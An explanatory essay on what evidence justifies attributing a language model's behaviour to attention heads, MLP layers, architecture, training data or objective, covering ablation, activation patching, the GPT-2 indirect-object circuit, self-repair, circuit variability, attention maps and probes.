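# What evidence licenses attributing a model's behaviour to attention, MLPs, architecture, data or training objective

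## What it means for a behaviour to come from a component

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers one piece at a time, using those probabilities to pick each piece. Engineers choose the network's general design, but training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Nobody wrote down the procedure by which a model recalls a capital city or declines to explain how to build a weapon. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out such procedures. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its name to "causal mechanisms" in *Mechanistic?* (2024), and its researchers often make causal statements, such as that a part of the network or a feature of the training produces a behaviour. These statements assert quite different things, and evidence for one kind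 often doesn't support another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out some normalisation steps:

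x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and it makes sense to ask what would happen without one of them. Removing a contribution would also change the outputs of later layers that take it as input, so subtracting it from the final vector is not enough to answer the question.

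The attention step consists of several parallel attention heads. A head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Some of its weights are used to score how relevant each earlier position is, and the rest determine what the head copies from the high-scoring positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer handles each position separately, so any information it uses about earlier words must have arrived through attention. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A component is any named part of the trained network, such as one head, one MLP layer or one direction in its activations. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular input, while the weights stay the same across inputs.

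Training sets the weights. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and a formula called the loss scores how bad the predictions were. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as requests paired with good answers or rewards for answers that people prefer. The training objective is whatever quantity training pushes up or down at a given stage.

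### Carrier claims and origin claims

Many models repeat the same phrase endlessly if they always pick the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Researchers have offered several explanations, but they explain different things.

One kind of explanation points to parts of the trained network. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so after "A B ... A" the model is more likely to produce B. Such a head could keep a loop going. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists particular neurons in MLP layers, which often sit downstream of induction heads and amplify the copying. These are carrier claims, meaning claims that a given part of the trained network produces the behaviour now.

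The other explanations are origin claims, about why the network came to behave this way. Some concern architecture. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial path-finding task. Where several moves were about equally good, small errors in the learned probabilities made the model favour a few of them, and the same bias recurred at the next similar decision. Greedy decoding turned this bias into a loop. Other origin claims concern data. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trained copies of GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that more repetition in the training text was associated with more in the output. Others concern the training objective. Welleck and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, observed that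 a transformer trained in the usual way predicted a token already present in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% in human text. They proposed a loss that penalises repeats.

An objective that rewards only accurate prediction can favour loops, as a small derivation by Pipis and colleagues shows. Suppose the training examples take the right next step of a proof with probability 0.7 and go back to restate something with probability 0.3, and the model cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones. Its loss is then lowest if it spreads the 0.7 evenly over the five steps, giving each 0.14. Restating keeps its 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move. Greedy decoding therefore restates, arrives at much the same situation, and restates again.

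So all four explanations can hold for one model. Attention makes a copying head possible, repetitive text and the next-token loss together build one, and the finished head does the copying. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the role of the training data. They estimated which samples did most to form induction heads in small models, and many were repetitive LaTeX or XML. Then they retrained with the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) suppressed. The heads formed late or weakly, whereas suppressing the same number of random samples made almost no difference. But the heads eventually reached comparable strength, so in this case the samples affected how quickly the heads developed more than how strong they became.

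Explanations of a behaviour conflict when someone claims to have found "the" cause rather than "a" cause. For instance, Li and colleagues disagree with Welleck and colleagues, arguing that the objective-based explanation reduces to repetition in the data. It is even harder to determine whether credit can be divided at all between causes that act together.

### Cause as what would change

To say that a behaviour comes from a component is to make a causal claim. The account of causation that best suits experiments on networks is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, which holds that X causes Y if some change to X, with the relevant background held fixed, would change Y. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this idea to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Researchers alter the parts of a supposed mechanism one at a time and see what each contributes.

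The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention on X to test whether it causes Y. The intervention must take over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it, and it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must also not be prompted by anything that affects Y by another route, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial can violate these conditions because patients given a useless drug may recover through the placebo effect, which comes from being given the drug rather than from the drug itself. An experimenter can make the same mistake inside a network by replacing an entire activation to test whether the model's output depends on the name stored in it, since this also changes everything else the vector carried.

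The background is part of the claim. For a change in X from x′ to x, the effect in circumstances B is the difference

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where "do" means that someone set the value and did not merely observe it. Whenever causes combine nonlinearly, as they do throughout a transformer, this difference can be large in one B and zero in another. A head may matter on one prompt and be idle on the next, or matter only while some other head is out of action.

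Four kinds of intervention do most of the work in this field:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input.
- Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, to measure the change in output.
- An architecture swap trains a new model with one design element changed and compares it with an otherwise matched model.
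- A training-data intervention adds, removes or alters training data and retrains, with the rest of the recipe held fixed.

Researchers can also change the objective and retrain. Ablation and patching act on a finished network, so they bear on carrier claims, which concern the component that carries out a behaviour. Retraining bears on origin claims, which concern what led the network to develop the behaviour. Because retraining changes nearly every weight at once, a successful experiment can still leave the carrier unknown.

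### What a testable claim has to name

The claim "this head causes repetition" can be tested only once it has a measured behaviour, a specified change, a comparison and a range of inputs. Research on repetition shows how much the conclusion depends on each.

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive units of text appears in it at least 20 times. On mathematics contest problems with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, measures something different under a similar name. The procedure starts from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly takes the most probable next token given only the last two, and records how often this settles into repeating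 a single token. Nobody has established how the two measures relate. Adding nine tokens of preceding text is enough to move the second across most of its range.

The choice of models to compare matters just as much. On Vera Zúñiga's measure, the transformer Pythia-160M scored 0.432, while similar-sized RWKV and Mamba models, which are not transformers, scored zero after training on the same text. These scores are not enough to credit the transformer architecture, because GPT-Neo-125M, another transformer trained on that text, scored 0.052. The model families also differ in training schedule, optimiser and other details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, and Vera Zúñiga declines to attribute the difference in scores to it.

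Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would add to the list the assumptions under which the experiment would single out the proposed mechanism. A patching experiment, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. They found no section on such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, nor in a second sample of thirty. However, the ten were hand-picked, and the coders of the thirty worked from titles and abstracts, where few authors would mention such a section. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the field's habits, but the demand that papers state these assumptions seems right.

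### Three rungs, and the case of refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. For aspirin, a seeing question is whether people who take it have fewer headaches, a doing question is whether my headache will go away if I take one, and an imagining question is whether the aspirin I took is the reason my headache went away. The paper proves that data from a lower level almost never settle a question on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as its example.

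At the level of association, a researcher records a layer's activations while the model refuses some prompts and complies with others, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two cases apart. If the classifier succeeds, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model uses the information.

A component's activation can predict a behaviour without causing it, because a third factor may drive both, which is called confounding. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but pushing it down by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, suppose an early layer of a model detects talk of weapons, and its signal reaches both a head in the middle of the network and, by a separate path, the final output, where it causes a refusal. The head's activation will predict refusal,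 perhaps perfectly, but overwriting it will leave the refusals unchanged. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because a head that drives refusal and a head that only registers the early signal can produce the same correlations. This problem arises easily in transformers because whatever an early component adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer, unless something cancels it.

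Researchers can avoid the confounder by overwriting the activation and checking whether the refusal rate changes. If it does, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Other components might have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism. The result also may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts devised to get around a model's refusals.

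The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that worked. An answer licenses a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely out of reach because they require a model of what else would have stayed the same, which ordinary patching does not supply. This looks too strict for raw activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network has no randomness of its own once the input and the intervention are fixed. A researcher can therefore rerun the prompt with one activation altered, keep any random choice of tokens the same, and see what would have happened. The objection does hold for claims about concepts. Whether the model "would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful" depends on which activations amount to recognising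 harm and on what else would have differed if the model had recognised it, and rerunning the prompt cannot settle either question.

Published claims are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods allowed. A language model did the initial grading, and the grades depended heavily on how it interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so this is better evidence of loose phrasing than of false findings.

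The rungs also apply to origin claims. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples shifted the refusal behaviour of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Such estimates can be used to choose which examples to intervene on. The intervention would be to fine-tune again without those examples and count the refusals. Chen and colleagues describe their own influence scores as a proxy that does not establish causation, so they retrained their models.

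## Choosing the right name: removing and transplanting parts of GPT-2

Refusal is hard to analyse because so many kinds of prompt provoke it. Researchers who wanted to explain one behaviour completely, head by head, began with something much narrower. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to work out how GPT-2 small gets this right. OpenAI released the model in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which makes it tiny compared with current models. The researchers explained the behaviour with a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task together. Few circuits have had as much scrutiny since, so this one is a good example of what removing and transplanting parts can establish.

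### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The study's main measure was the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d makes Mary e^d times as probable as John. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since such a sentence could also continue with a word like "the" or "his".

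The logit difference suits this work because the logits are (apart from a normalisation step) a linear function of the final residual stream, so a head's direct contribution is a simple amount added or subtracted. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other parts of the model have contributed (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Taking a difference also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, so the measure tracks the choice between Mary and John rather than the model's general expectation of a name.

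Wang and colleagues found the heads involved by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what that head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the head had been contributing to it directly. They then repeated this to find which earlier heads those heads depended on, and identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, a head "attends" to the positions it scores as most relevant.

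| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Supply the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
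| Name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested whether some of these heads do what their names suggest. When they simulated a name mover attending entirely to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal steering the name movers away from "John" mostly encodes the position of the first "John", and much less the name itself, which nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone. Altering the position information in the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing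 the name but keeping its position produced less than 8%.

If the account is right and the model picks Mary because John is the name that occurs twice, an extra mention of Mary should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John resulted in a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

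The researchers left the MLP layers alone except in early tests. In those tests, removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. The study therefore supports claims about which attention heads move the names around, but not the claim that attention, rather than the MLP layers, does the task.

### Three tests for a circuit

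A list of heads with plausible roles may still leave out an important head or include a useless one. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote F(C) for the average logit difference with every head outside the circuit C ablated, and F(M) for the full model's average logit difference, which is 3.56. They used these quantities to set three tests for the circuit.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
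- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay alike after losing the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a deliberate search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09. That happens to be 87% of 3.56 as well, but here a high percentage is bad.
- **Minimality:** for every head there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. All 26 passed, though a few of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

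The completeness failure deserves the most attention. After the same heads are removed from the circuit and the model, the two differ only in the heads that the circuit leaves out, so a gap of 3.09 means that some of those heads can matter a lot.

Faithfulness was easy to achieve. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads and fewer heads of some other kinds, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it failed the completeness test more easily, as even random subsets of heads exposed large gaps. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete circuit.

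### What to put in place of a removed part

Ablating a head replaces its output with another value, which can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. If performance then collapses, the cause may be that unusual state rather than the loss of what the head was doing.

*Zero ablation* replaces a head's output with zeros. Later layers may have come to rely on the head's average output, in which case zero is itself a strange input. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

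*Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over some set of sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information, which those sentences share, and removed the information about which name occurs twice. An average can still be a value the network never produces. For example, if a head writes +4 for one kind of sentence and −4 for another, its mean is 0.

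*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on one other sentence. The network does produce each replacement output, but the combination is unusual because some heads are in effect processing one sentence while the rest process another. Resampling can also insert false information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, saw this in a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, on the task of recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling from an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because the inserted activations made the wrong answer more likely.

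The choice of replacement also affects what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so that the right circuit was not in doubt. One of its connections carried only the position of each token. That connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input. In GPT-2, zero ablation would also test for whatever makes the model expect a name, which Wang and colleagues' mean ablation leaves in place.

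Miller and colleagues then re-tested the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads at particular token positions and reported 87%. Seemingly small departures from that recipe moved the score a long way:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave a median well over 100%. The circuit then preferred Mary more strongly than the full model does.
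- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for individual connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred John.
- Sentences that mention John first scored higher than sentences that mention Mary first.

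The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they divided first. Scores for individual sentences also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

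Separate experiments support the claim that the name movers copy names, so none of this is a reason to doubt it. But the 87% figure depends on both the circuit and the ablation method used to test it, and a faithfulness score reported without its ablation method means very little.

### Transplanting in both directions

Activation patching needs two runs. The clean run uses a sentence on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses a similar sentence on which it doesn't. For instance, the corrupted sentence might have Mary giving the drink, so that the right answer is John. The researcher can then transplant an activation in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (often called denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour can do without the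 original. A common way to put the results on one scale is the recovery score:

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. For a restoring patch, R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the behaviour. For a corrupting patch, R is 1 if the patch has no effect and 0 if it completely removes the behaviour.

These directions can give opposite impressions of the same head. Imagine two heads, A and B, that each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The table shows the result of patching A alone. Patching B alone would give the same numbers.

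| How the heads combine | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: +3 if both output 1, otherwise −3 | −3, so R = 0: no effect | −3, so R = 0: behaviour gone |
| OR: +3 if at least one outputs 1, otherwise −3 | +3, so R = 1: behaviour restored | +3, so R = 1: no effect |
| Sum: −3 + 3A + 3B | 0, so R = 0.5: half restored | 0, so R = 0.5: half lost |

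With the AND gate, someone who only restores activations will conclude that neither head matters, and someone who only corrupts them will conclude that both are indispensable. With the OR gate, restoring either head makes it look like the full explanation, while corrupting either makes it look irrelevant. The two directions agree only when the heads' contributions add, which is also the only case where it makes sense to say that each head supplies half of the behaviour. The AND and OR cases are interactions, where the effect of one head depends on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda expect to find AND-like arrangements where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like ones where heads duplicate each other's work.

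It is also easy to infer too much from a successful restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's copying. Corrupting the head would show that it matters too. So restoring can find a single late stage that carries all the information needed, while corrupting tends to find the parts all along the chain, unless some have substitutes.

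Patching can detect only parts that respond to the difference between the original sentence and the corrupted one, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher corrupts the input. This choice matters in the work on factual recall. A transplanted head that restores a behaviour is sufficient for it only while the rest of the network is still running.

### When other parts make up for the loss

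Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found an OR-like arrangement when they removed all three known name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged network, they found other heads that were now supplying the name, and they labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight had closely resembled ordinary name movers. Two of the others had attended equally to both names and copied both. Removal alone would therefore have suggested that the original name movers barely matter, although they were the main direct source of the answer in the intact model.

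McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. They distinguished two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the top answer's logit changes if the layer's own contribution goes missing and every later layer carries on as before. The total effect is the change when the later layers are free to react:

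total effect = direct effect + change in what later layers contribute

For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later ones. McGrath and colleagues traced this to two changes in later layers. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that had been adding 1.0 to the logit would then appear, when removed, to have added only 0.3.

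It is strange that a network learns to cope with damage it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the cause. This training technique switches off random parts of the network at each step, which rewards having backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and they say this disproves the suggestion. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. Retraining GPT-2 without dropout would test this.

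Self-repair also happens with heads that have no obvious stand-ins. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes tests from 2019 in which researchers removed the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier transformer, one by one and found that removing most of them made little difference. If removing a part has little effect, the part might have been idle, or another part might have taken over its work. Removing several parts together or measuring the part's direct effect can help distinguish these cases.

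In many recent models, layers partly cancel each other even when nobody has removed anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer in such a model therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the net effect understates how much the removed layer was writing. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so habits researchers formed when ablating GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

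### How far the measurements vary

Most of the figures so far are averages over many sentences, and papers on circuits seldom report the uncertainty in such figures. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one sentence at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across sentences was close to half its mean.

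That much variation is manageable when estimating an average, since the standard error over 100 sentences would be about 5% of the mean. It causes more trouble when a program selects which of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections belong in a circuit. Patching so many connections exactly is slow, so these programs usually estimate the effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of those estimates often exceeded the mean. Many connections then fall near the cut-off, and small changes in the data determine whether they are included.

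Méloux and colleagues re-ran such a program on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three small models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561. It was higher for circuits found from freshly generated sentences (0.790) and from paraphrased prompts (0.799). They tentatively suggest that researchers should show an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. All three averages are below that, though the last two only slightly. Changing the program's settings could reduce the overlap much further, in one case to 0.086 with a typical circuit for the same task.

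Some of this instability comes from the search method rather than the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a different estimator, which finds circuits that vary less when the data change and are about as faithful. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that scores depend on which name comes first. If the model handles the two word orders somewhat differently, a single circuit for "the task" combines at least two mechanisms, and its composition will depend on the mix of sentences.

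*Certified Interventional Fidelity* presents a method for computing confidence intervals for patching and ablation results that stay valid even if the researcher decides when to stop while watching the results come in. In trials that included indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, high-fidelity claims held up, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. The researcher has to state the range of sentences and interventions in advance, and the interval covers only that range. It cannot show whether mean or resample ablation was the right choice.

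### Many circuits that pass the same tests

More data would shrink the sampling error, but there might still be more than one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They also counted the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as a chain of logic gates, and found 45,543 readings in total that were consistent with the activations.

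It is unclear how this carries over to language models. In further tests, the median number of valid explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, which suggests that a model with billions of parameters could have far more. But the number fell when one network had to learn several logic functions at once, and it may be lower in language models for the same reason, since they have to do many different things.

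Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Their program learns which connections to keep so that the model still favours the right name when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the program again with a penalty for reusing its connections. This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though it is about twice the 46 connections that two random selections of those sizes would share.

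They also explain why this might happen. If many connections each add a little to the logit difference, many different selections will add up to enough. Suppose a hundred connections each contribute 0.1. Any forty of them give Mary a lead of 4, so every such selection will pass an accuracy test, even though two such selections may have no connections in common. Unlike backup heads, which contribute only after the model is damaged, these connections all contribute in the ordinary run, and there is no more reason to call one selection of forty the mechanism than another.

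The circuits do share a core of connections, which might be the real mechanism. When Chen and colleagues ran their search twenty times from different random starting points, without the penalty, all twenty circuits had 20 connections in common, whereas twenty random selections would almost certainly have none. With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all twenty circuits, and these 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. The team reduced them to three, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. But when they split the task by word order, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three.

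The smallest circuit, with three connections, is a good argument against narrowing the choice by size, as others would do. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to a single attention head, head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a *negative* name mover, one that lowers the logit of the names it attends to and works against the right answer in the intact model. With its other inputs at zero, the head has nothing to base its relevance scores on, so it presumably attends to all positions equally. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John's logit would fall further. If that is right, the smallest circuit gets the answer by a shortcut quite unlike what the full model does. However, removing any one of the three connections from the intact model hardly affected its accuracy, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. This complicates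 the explanation, because such a large loss is surprising if the head normally works against the right answer.

A stricter test seems more promising than a preference for small circuits. Chen and colleagues also tried another search program, which can look for circuits that get the right name or for circuits that match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the program aimed only at the right name, and 0.340 when it had to match all the probabilities. Part of the variety therefore came from the looser test, but even under the stricter one some pairs shared only about a third of their combined connections.

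## Arithmetic and time questions: attention heads that pass some tests and fail another

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by intervening on GPT-2. Many claims about components start from reading a network's internal values without changing them, which takes less work. A researcher can look at where a head attends, train a classifier on its activations, or translate its output into words. These methods help researchers choose what to test, but each has led people to credit parts that the model doesn't need. Heads involved in sums and clock times raise a further problem, because a head can also pass removal and repair tests without doing what its label suggests.

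### Attention maps

A head gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so they are easy to draw as a heat map over the text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the highlighted words produced the answer. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, with an attention layer on top. One network judged a film review to be negative while attending mainly to the word "waste". Keeping everything else fixed, they found a very different set of weights, highlighting "was", that gave the same verdict. Across film reviews, the weights also correlated only modestly (about 0.3) with how much the output changed when they deleted each word.

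Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each review, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to attend differently while making the same predictions. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave the original and new weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones, so the originals contained information about which words mattered. On one of two medical tasks, though, the new weights did just as well.

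Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that an attention map gives one possible explanation, not the only one. That seems right for the networks in the dispute, but a map of one transformer head is weaker evidence. It shows where the head reads from, but not what it copies or whether any later layer uses the result. In the transformer studies that Kadem and Zheng review, the heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and researchers could remove some of them with negligible effect.

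### Probes

A probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A high score might only mean that the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and training probes to predict the tags, which a probe can do only by memorising words. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. A linear probe scored almost as well on the real task (97.2%) but only 71.2% on the random one, so its accuracy on the real task is stronger evidence that ELMo's activations encode part of speech.

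The control task is imperfect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same random tag, and so rewards pure memorising in a way the real task does not.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information that a probe could read from BERT to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting this information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so much of the damage, but not all, came from the number of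 directions deleted. Probes identified the beginnings of phrases nearly as accurately, at 85.1%, yet deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to BERT's predictions.

In those runs, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions. BERT therefore seems to use this information slightly when predicting a hidden word, and an earlier layer may use it more.

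Newer models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, after splitting the model's activations into thousands of features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. They report that removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. The difference was much smaller on held-out statements, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. The probe-only features were therefore a better guide than random ones to what the model uses, but still a poor guide.

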